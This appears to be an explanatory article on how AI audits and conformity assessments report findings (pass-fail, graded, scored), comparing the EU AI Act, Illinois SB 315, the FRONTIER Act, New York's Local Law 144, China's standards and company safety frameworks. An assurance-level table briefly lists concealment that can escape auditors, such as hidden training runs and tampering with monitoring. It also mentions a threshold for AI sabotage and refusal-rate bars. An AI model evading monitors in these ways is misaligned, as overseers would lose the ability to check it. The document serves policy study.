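# Pass-Fail and Graded Findings in AI Audits and Conformity Assessments

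## What an audit finding is and the forms it can take

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against requirements set beforehand. These requirements can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with each requirement and reports the result. Some auditors report only whether the company complies. Others grade its performance on a scale, much as a restaurant inspector may award a letter.

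Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, food supply chains or consumer products. They propose regular audits of "frontier" developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many of these developers have published a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that twelve companies had a framework by May 2025, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own.

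### From requirement to overall opinion

Auditing had a vocabulary long before AI, and much of it comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their broadest term is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The term applies to products, services, processes, people, organisations and claims, and it covers testing, inspection, auditing and certification. An assessor may also demonstrate that the requirements are not fulfilled. Sellers often need a conformity assessment before they can put a product on the market.

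The same vocabulary classifies assessments by who carries them out. A developer that checks its own model performs a first-party assessment, and so does a consultant who works under the developer's control. A customer who checks the model before buying it performs a second-party assessment. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the developer and has no interest in the model as a user. The company being examined is called the auditee, and it often chooses and pays the auditor.

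ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) names the steps of an audit. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous cyber abilities before release. That promise is the requirement, which ISO calls an audit criterion. The auditor collects verifiable evidence relevant to the requirement, such as test logs, release dates, and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. The auditor then compares the evidence with the requirement to reach a finding, for instance that the company tested four of its five new models before release. Most audits cover many requirements and so produce many findings. The auditor considers all the findings together, in light of the audit's purpose, to reach an overall opinion, which ISO calls the audit conclusion. The rule for combining findings into an overall opinion is an aggregation rule. Auditors may state it openly ("one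 failure fails the whole") or leave it to professional judgement.

Some assessments end in a formal statement. In the process described by Carnahan and Phelps (2018) in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an assessor examines the object, someone decides whether the evidence shows that it meets the requirements, and an organisation then issues an attestation, a statement that it does. A manufacturer's attestation about its own product is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, while attestation by an independent body is called certification and produces a certificate. According to the primer, suppliers' declarations are generally used where a nonconforming product would do little harm, or where authorities can penalise the seller or take the product off the market. Repeat checks, known as surveillance, keep either kind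 of statement valid over time. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, repeats this caveat from the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

A certifier either issues a certificate or withholds it. The audit report behind the certificate may be far more detailed, but few outsiders see it. Homewood and colleagues point out that technology companies advertise their certification to security standards but show the underlying report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

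### Verdicts, grades, scores and plain reports

A pass-fail verdict is a conclusion with two possible values. It needs a bar, the minimum the auditee must reach to pass. A graded finding is a conclusion on an ordered scale of three or more values, which can be letters, numbers, or words such as "partially compliant". The wording of ISO's guidelines is compatible with both. The guidelines define an audit as determining "the extent to which" the auditee fulfils the criteria, which suggests a matter of degree, but they also say that a finding indicates either conformity or nonconformity. Auditors can also record opportunities for improvement and good practices as comments alongside the two-valued finding.

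A numerical score is a graded finding that can be averaged, but averaging requires extra assumptions. Verbal grades only rank findings, with "partially compliant" above "noncompliant" and below "compliant". An auditor who replaces these grades with 0, 0.5 and 1 and averages them across requirements assumes that the middle grade lies exactly halfway between the other two, and that a point gained on one requirement makes up for a point lost on another.

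Maturity levels are a narrower measure of how established a company's way of working is. At the lowest level, staff improvise. At higher levels they follow a written procedure every time, and near the top they measure the results and improve the procedure. A company can have a mature process and still get a bad outcome, or get a good one by luck.

Assessors can also report only what the evidence shows. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for test results in plain units of measurement and for inspections that consist of examination alone. Carnahan and Phelps likewise treat testing as a source of information on which someone may later base an attestation. Reports on AI models can also take this form. In one sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, an evaluator states that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That statement contains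 no passing threshold or grade, so the reader has to decide whether the result is good enough.

Whatever form a finding takes, the auditor needs a way to handle missing evidence. An auditor who could not see the test logs does not know whether the company ran the tests, so neither "met" nor "unmet" is accurate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with existing practice in financial auditing. Without a rule like this, a company could get a better finding by withholding a bad record than by showing it.

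### Tiers of risk, of assurance and of findings

People who write about AI oversight use "tier" and "level" for three separate scales. Tiers of risk rank AI systems by how much harm they could do. The EU's AI Act, for example, places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and many safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Tiers of assurance rank audits by how much confidence they justify, given their depth and the auditor's access. Tiers of findings rank how well the auditee did. The choice between pass-fail and graded results concerns only tiers of findings. A regulator could sort systems into five classes of risk and still want a pass-fail result for each one.

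Assurance and findings are the easier pair to confuse, because both appear in the audit report and a higher level sounds better for both. Brundage and colleagues developed the most complete assurance scale for frontier AI, which has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system; access through the developer's programming interface and a limited amount of non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and actual practice |
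| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal safety documents, interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
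| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on computing hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend that every frontier developer undergo audits at AAL-1 or above, and that the few most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they judged that only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year with some investment, and gave uncertain dates from 2027 onwards for the two highest levels. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that.

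Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A favourable finding with low assurance is more likely to mislead, such as a clean result from a three-week audit in which the auditor took the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues explain that most of their examples are favourable because the auditor and company work together, and the company may be able to fix a problem before the results come out. A published finding may therefore describe the company after such fixes, and a reader who wants to know how it behaved beforehand would also need the earlier finding.

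### How a reviewer turns a promise into a finding

Assessors also need to settle whether they are reviewing compliance or adequacy. In a compliance review, the assessor checks whether a company does what its own framework or the law says. In an adequacy review, the assessor judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the safety of the cord and leaves out the heating element, so it cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Similarly, a developer could keep every promise in a weak framework and earn a full pass for compliance. Grading compliance on a finer scale would not help, because the fault is in the framework's requirements.

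The meaning of "audit" varies by source. Homewood and colleagues call a voluntary check against a company's own policy a "review" and reserve "audit" for more formal checks, typically against legal duties. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both, and include evaluation of the company against industry best practice.

Homewood and colleagues set out three ways to assess compliance with a safety framework. The simplest is to grade each commitment as written. The grade can be pass or fail, a degree of compliance (such as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant), or a degree of confidence that the company complies, from "not at all confident" to "fully confident". They note that reviewers rarely use the confidence scale. It also mixes the reviewer's level of assurance into the finding, so a middling grade could mean either that the company partly kept its promise or that it kept the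 promise in full but gave the reviewer little proof. Direct grading is inexpensive, and outsiders can match the results to the published framework line by line, but many commitments are vague. For example, a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's abilities doesn't specify how much feedback, from whom, or whether anyone has to act on it.

Reviewers can remove some of that vagueness if the company first breaks its commitments into controls, meaning specific policies, processes or technical measures. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with the aim of keeping a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, accurate after release. Under it they list five controls:

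- two team members who monitor the safety case
- a protocol for escalating incidents to the engineer on call
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a review of the threat model every quarter
- a meeting about the safety case after each release

The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective, answers yes or no for each, and notes deviations and uncertainty. Staff may find such controls easier to follow than a broad promise, but the company has more preparation to do, and a rigid list may fit badly once new risks emerge. Counting the yes answers distinguishes a developer with four of five controls in place from one with none, so an assessor can form a graded overall opinion from pass-fail findings.

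The maturity option instead starts with a scale and converts it to a yes or no. The reviewer rates each process on five levels: reactive, repeatable, defined and managed, sustained, and optimized. Homewood and colleagues apply the scale to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, the company makes few or no such forecasts. At level 2, it has described its process and repeats the forecasts on a regular cycle. At level 3, it consistently follows a fully described process and incorporates the forecasts into management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of elite forecasters. Each process also has a target level. If the target is level 3, as it often is, levels 1 and 2 count as noncompliant with the commitment behind the process, and levels 3 to 5 count as compliant. The company, or a firm it hires, draws up this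 scheme before the review, so the company may help set the standard it is judged against.

The levels remain useful inside the company, where a reviewer can point to the component that holds a process back. But Homewood and colleagues warn that such a framework is expensive to build and may draw attention away from problems that need a single fix. None of the three packages they suggest for companies uses maturity levels. In the "minimalist" package, reviewers grade the commitments directly, and in the two more demanding ones they check controls.

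### One audit, four results

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains ten commitments, and an auditor finds that the developer has met seven, partly met two and left one unmet. How that record looks to outsiders depends on the rule for reporting it.

Under a rule that every commitment must pass, the developer fails because of the one unmet commitment, however the two partial cases are judged. Someone who sees only the verdict learns that at least one commitment fell short, but not which one, by how much, or whether any others did. If the auditor instead had to pass or fail each commitment separately, each partial case would have to count as one or the other, and the same conduct could result in seven passes or nine.

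A substantial-compliance rule is more forgiving. The developer passes if none of its departures from the framework are material, meaning large enough to matter to the people who rely on the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a test of this kind in the annual audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers. Whether the invented developer passes depends on which commitment it broke. Most auditors would probably pass it if it published a promised summary after forty days instead of thirty, but probably not if it released a model without the promised test for biological-weapons abilities. The count is seven, two and one in both cases. A reader who sees only the word "substantially" cannot tell which departures the auditor would consider material, or whether another auditor would agree.

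The auditor could instead give an opinion on each commitment at one of three levels, as auditors of large online platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. The report then lists seven commitments as compliant, two as partially compliant and one as noncompliant. Readers can see which commitments fell short, but they get no overall answer, so a buyer or regulator making a decision must choose their own rule for combining the findings. The middle level can also include very different cases. One of the two partially compliant commitments might be a quarterly review that took place three times out of four, and the other a protocol that exists on paper but that no engineer has ever used.

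Finally, the auditor can compute a score, with one mark for a commitment met, half a mark for one partly met and none for one unmet:

(7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.80, or 80%.

The number is easy to compare across companies and years, but quite different records can produce the same number. The table shows the invented developer, in the fourth row, alongside five others.

| Met / partly met / unmet | Every commitment must pass | Score with half marks |
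|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | Pass | 100% |
| 9 / 1 / 0 | Fail | 95% |
| 8 / 0 / 2 | Fail | 80% |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | Fail | 80% |
| 6 / 4 / 0 | Fail | 80% |
| 0 / 0 / 10 | Fail | 0% |

The pass-fail column gives the same result to a developer with one partial lapse and to a developer that ignored its whole framework. The score separates those two, but it gives the same 80% to a developer that left two commitments completely unmet and to one that made at least some progress on all ten.

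The score also depends on choices that the number doesn't show. If a partly met commitment earns a credit of *c* instead of one half, the invented developer's score is (7 + 2*c*) / 10, which ranges from 70% to 90% as *c* goes from 0 to 1. The auditor also chooses whether to weight the commitments equally. If the unmet commitment was the biological-weapons test and the auditor counts it five times as heavily as each of the others, the weights add up to 14, the developer still earns 8, and its score drops to 57%.

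## What AI laws and standards ask an assessor to conclude

Whoever orders an audit usually decides how the auditor must report it, and for AI that is increasingly a legislature. None of the AI laws and bills described here requires the assessor to award a grade. Most require a finding on whether the system or company complies, along with written detail. They differ in what counts as compliance, who may read the detail, and what happens if the assessor finds noncompliance. The three-level opinions under the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to a legal grading scheme, but that law covers online platforms.

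### Certificate or refusal in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or identify people by their faces. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

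In hiring, education, credit and most of the other uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own systems. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and examines its technical documents "to assess the compliance of the AI system with the relevant essential requirements". If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, without needing prior approval from anyone outside.

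Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires.

If a system conforms, the notified body "shall issue a Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If not, it "shall refuse to issue" one and give the provider "detailed reasons for its refusal". The certificate can carry conditions, and if the system later stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem. The law therefore allows some outcomes between unconditional certification and refusal, but it has no graded scale.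 Buyers see the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number if one took part, and the mark looks the same whether the system barely met the requirements or far exceeded them.

Many of the requirements are matters of degree. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and the provider must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". Someone has to define thresholds for those phrases before an assessor can pass or fail a system. The EU left much of that work to its standards bodies, which fell behind schedule, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the requirements. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to move the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

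General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, need no certificate and get no CE mark, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on their providers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, to check compliance or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can then require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not prescribe how evaluators express their conclusions, so an expert could report test results, a grade or a plain statement of noncompliance. The Commission would still have to decide whether the provider had broken the law.

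### Substantial compliance in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of the company rather than the product. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. From January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California's SB 53 also binds companies to their own frameworks, but Illinois was the first state to add a mandatory audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

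The quotations here come from the bill as the Senate passed it on 21 May 2026, with four amendments adopted that day. Earlier versions are still online. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a record of the bill's progress, lists no further amendment before the House approved the bill 110 to 0 on 27 May. The governor signed it on 6 July.

The auditor's report must include "a description of whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied" with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements. The auditor must describe any "material deviations", explain the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. The report must set out the methods and evidence used and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must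 sign it.

So the Act sets a yes-or-no question for the overall conclusion and leaves the form of the more detailed findings open. Even for the overall conclusion, it requires only "a description of whether", which is weaker than requiring an opinion in set words, as in the audit of company accounts. The wording would allow an auditor to answer "yes, except for the following" or add a scale. If different firms do this in different ways, readers will struggle to compare their reports.

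The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, protection against model theft, and risks from the developer's internal use of the model. The developer has to describe its approach to each. The Act has little on how good the framework must be, so the audit is a review of compliance rather than adequacy.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those grounds allow. So a reader may learn that the auditor found a material deviation in an area such as the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not what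 the deviation was.

An unfavourable conclusion leads to a penalty only if the attorney general sues, which the Act allows when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court, rather than an auditor, therefore weighs the degree of failure when setting the penalty. Because the penalty clause omits the word "substantially", its wording would allow a lawsuit over a smaller breach even after a favourable audit.

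#### Who decides what "substantial" means

The Act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviation", or require any state agency to define them, so the auditor must be the first to decide what they mean. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these offer limited help with a question this new. Accountants have long set materiality in money, often starting from about 5% of pre-tax profit, but there is no comparable figure for a skipped biological-weapons test or a risk assessment that came after the model's release.

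The developer also influences the auditor's finding, because it writes the framework and chooses the auditor. The Act bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. It doesn't stop a developer from writing commitments so vague that they are hard to materially deviate from.

Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue under the Act. A court that decides a case will have to determine whether the developer broke its framework, but it may never need to interpret "substantially", because the Act uses that word for the audit report and not in the penalty clause. Auditors' practice could therefore determine the word's meaning for years. A published list of examples, or a rule that some breaches are always material, would make auditors' conclusions easier to compare.

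### Federal bills and the question of adequacy

Members of Congress have borrowed the Illinois formula. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual report on whether a large developer "has substantially complied" with its own framework, and it repeats the Illinois clause about material deviations almost word for word. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties and referred to two House committees.

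What the bill adds is an adequacy review for the biggest companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements as tiered by the size of the developer:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It needs the compliance audit.
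- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It needs the audit and also continuing assessment by an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department would license.

The verifier would have to judge whether the company's framework and practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The US House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This definition sets a threshold, but it is hard to apply. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research for millions of people against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could disagree about whether the mitigation is acceptable even if they agreed about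 every test result.

At least every six months, the verifier sends the government and the company a report with a detailed assessment, "any identified failure, deficiency, or material weakness", and recommended corrective actions. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

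The bill doesn't define or rank the terms "failure, deficiency, or material weakness", so they work as a list of things to report. In financial audits, by contrast, a material weakness ranks above lesser deficiencies. The verifier's opinion on the company's response can only be that it is adequate or that it is not. Because the opinion covers actions that the company "intends to take", the verifier may give it before anyone has repaired anything. A verifier can therefore report a serious problem and still give a favourable opinion if the company promises a good enough repair. Government officials could order another assessment later to check that the company followed through.

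If the verifier decides that a model's risk is unacceptable and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A verifier that learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds has seven days to file a supplement. A verifier could also lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. That exception gives verifiers a reason to record every weakness they see instead of only issuing a pass.

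The July text left much to future regulations, including minimum requirements for the assessments, so officials could still impose a common form. Even with a legal definition of "acceptable," it is uncertain whether assessors could meet such requirements reliably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

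The sponsors have since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compares it with two competing proposals, a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An approval decision has to either allow the release, possibly with conditions, or refuse it, however detailed the evaluation behind it. MONITOR's prospects are unclear. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

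Anthropic has circulated an AI safety bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator's unfavourable finding would therefore be evidence in a lawsuit but would not by itself stop a release.

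State legislators have also addressed the market for assessors. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI developers or their products, and early versions offered certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The bill fixed the form of the conclusion, a certificate, but would have the private bodies propose much of the standard behind it. Virginia's HB 797 proposed a similar scheme of independent verifiers. California's AB 1405 provided for a state register of auditors and rules on their independence, but left the form of the conclusion to whichever law or contract called for the audit.

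### Auditors by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a safety accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of control: internal controls on their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

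Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. So an auditor may start work a month before the company finishes the standards that the audit is supposed to apply. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

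Neither account of the accord mentions a requirement to answer "whether the controls are working" with a yes or no, or in any other set form, or a duty to publish the answer. One company could commission a pass-fail verdict, another a maturity score, and a third a confidential list of recommendations, and all three could say that they had kept the promise. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That freedom matters more than the missing form, because a company that chooses which controls the auditor examines can get a good result under any reporting rule.

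### Nonconformities, ratios and pass rates

Three existing schemes reach conclusions in other ways. One sorts failures by seriousness before giving a verdict, one publishes numbers without a verdict, and one derives the verdict from numbers.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. An organisation hires a certification body to audit its system, usually voluntarily or because customers want a certificate. Under the general rules for such bodies, a failure to meet a requirement is either a major or a minor nonconformity. A major one "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results", and a minor one does not. Several minor failures of the same requirement can add up to a major one if they indicate a systemic problem.

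Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one an acceptable plan is enough. A company with no nonconformities and a company with six minor ones and a plan for each can therefore get the same certificate, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. It covers the management system and not the models, so it is weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

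New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit, but it sets no pass mark for the audit. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The employer has to publish the ratios. Federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Under the city's law, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has still satisfied the audit requirement, though it might lose a discrimination case.

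In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that New York City's law requires for job applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules read that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own tool fits, so coverage can depend heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted and by whom. Illinois's law instead defines the companies it covers by revenue and computing power.

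Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible city department received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The low number of published audits doesn't show that publishing ratios is ineffective, because employers could easily avoid the law and had little reason to fear a penalty. A pass mark would not have changed either of those conditions.

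China turns measurements into verdicts. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard that grew out of it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider or an outside assessor tests the service and reports whether it meets each requirement. Providers submit the assessment to the authorities when they register a service for the public. Many of the requirements concern political and social content, so a pass means something quite different from a pass under a Western safety framework. The main numerical bars are:

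- **Training data:** at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items must be acceptable when people check it by hand.
- **Answers:** at least 90% of the answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The two refusal thresholds are meant to counterbalance each other. A model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second, so a provider can't pass by making the service useless. With a fixed number, assessors also don't have to argue about what "substantial" means, though they still have to decide whether each answer is acceptable. Chance can determine the result for services near the threshold. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% will pass about one time in six, while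 a model at 91% will fail about one time in eight. The assessor knows the exact percentage either way, and a scheme could publish it beside the verdict with almost no extra work.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Assessor and yardstick | Form of the conclusion | Who sees it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider or notified body, against legal requirements | Fixed: conforms or not; a certificate may carry conditions | Buyers see the CE mark; authorities can see the documents | No lawful sale without conformity |
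| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission or its experts, against providers' legal duties | Open | Commission and provider | Required fixes, market limits, fines |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Independent auditor, against the Act and the developer's framework | Fixed at the top (substantially complied or not); open below | Public and state officials see a redacted report | Attorney general may sue over breaches |
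| FRONTIER Act audit, July text | Independent auditor, against the developer's framework | Same as Illinois | Public and officials see a redacted report | Attorney general may sue over breaches |
| FRONTIER Act verification, July text | Licensed verifier, against "acceptable" risk mitigation | Written weaknesses, then a fixed opinion: fixes adequate or not | Government sees the report; public sees a redacted copy | Corrective action; emergency order if risk is imminent |
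| California SB 813, as proposed | Private certifier, against standards it helps to set | Fixed: certified or not | Public can learn of the certificate | Some protection in lawsuits in early versions |
| White House accord | External auditor, against the company's own controls | Open | The board committee; no known duty to publish | No legal consequence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body, against the standard | Fixed: certificate or none, with major and minor nonconformities behind it | Public sees the certificate; the client sees the report | Correction of major failures before certification |
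| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent auditor, no pass mark | Fixed: impact ratios and no verdict | Public | Employer may use the tool whatever the ratio |
| China's generative AI requirements | Provider or outside assessor, against numerical bars | Fixed: meets each requirement or not | Authorities | Decision on registration of the service |

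## How company safety frameworks decide whether a model may go ahead

California and Illinois hold AI developers to the safety frameworks they write for themselves, so what an auditor can find depends on what the developers promise in them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

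Most of these frameworks split the decision about a new model into two questions. Has the model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon? If it has, are the company's safeguards good enough for that capability? The model can go ahead if it is below the threshold or if the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise, the company has to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.

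Frameworks usually have several levels, which are tiers of risk rather than grades for the company. The decisions are yes or no, both on whether a model has reached a given level and on whether the company releases it.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

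| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | Four thresholds, each for a different threat | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Test for going ahead | Benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

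Anthropic's thresholds cover help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on for high-stakes work, and the automation of research. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level without enough safeguards. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels to identify significant but lesser risks earlier. A model that reaches neither level automatically counts as acceptable. If a model reaches a Critical level, staff use a safety case to help assess the risk remaining after safeguards. For misuse risks, they make this assessment only for releases outside the company.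 For models that could speed up AI research, they also make it for high-risk internal uses. Failing the assessment doesn't stop further development of either kind of model.

None of the three companies puts a number on "acceptable" or "sufficiently", so the second question calls for judgement even though the answer is yes or no. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also lets staff consider competitors' safeguards. If equally capable public models have few safeguards, staff may conclude that one more release adds little risk, and they may accept security that only matches what others use. A company could therefore pass because its competitors have weak safeguards. Anthropic permits similar comparisons, but when one plays a major role in a decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,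 must also approve the risk report.

Outsiders have little say in any of these decisions. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new Tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. Some outside groups grade the companies themselves, as the Future of Life Institute does in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but no framework makes a release depend on such a grade.

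### When the evidence is unclear

Tests can show that a model is clearly above or below a threshold, but often they don't. A yes-or-no rule needs a default answer for when the result is unclear.

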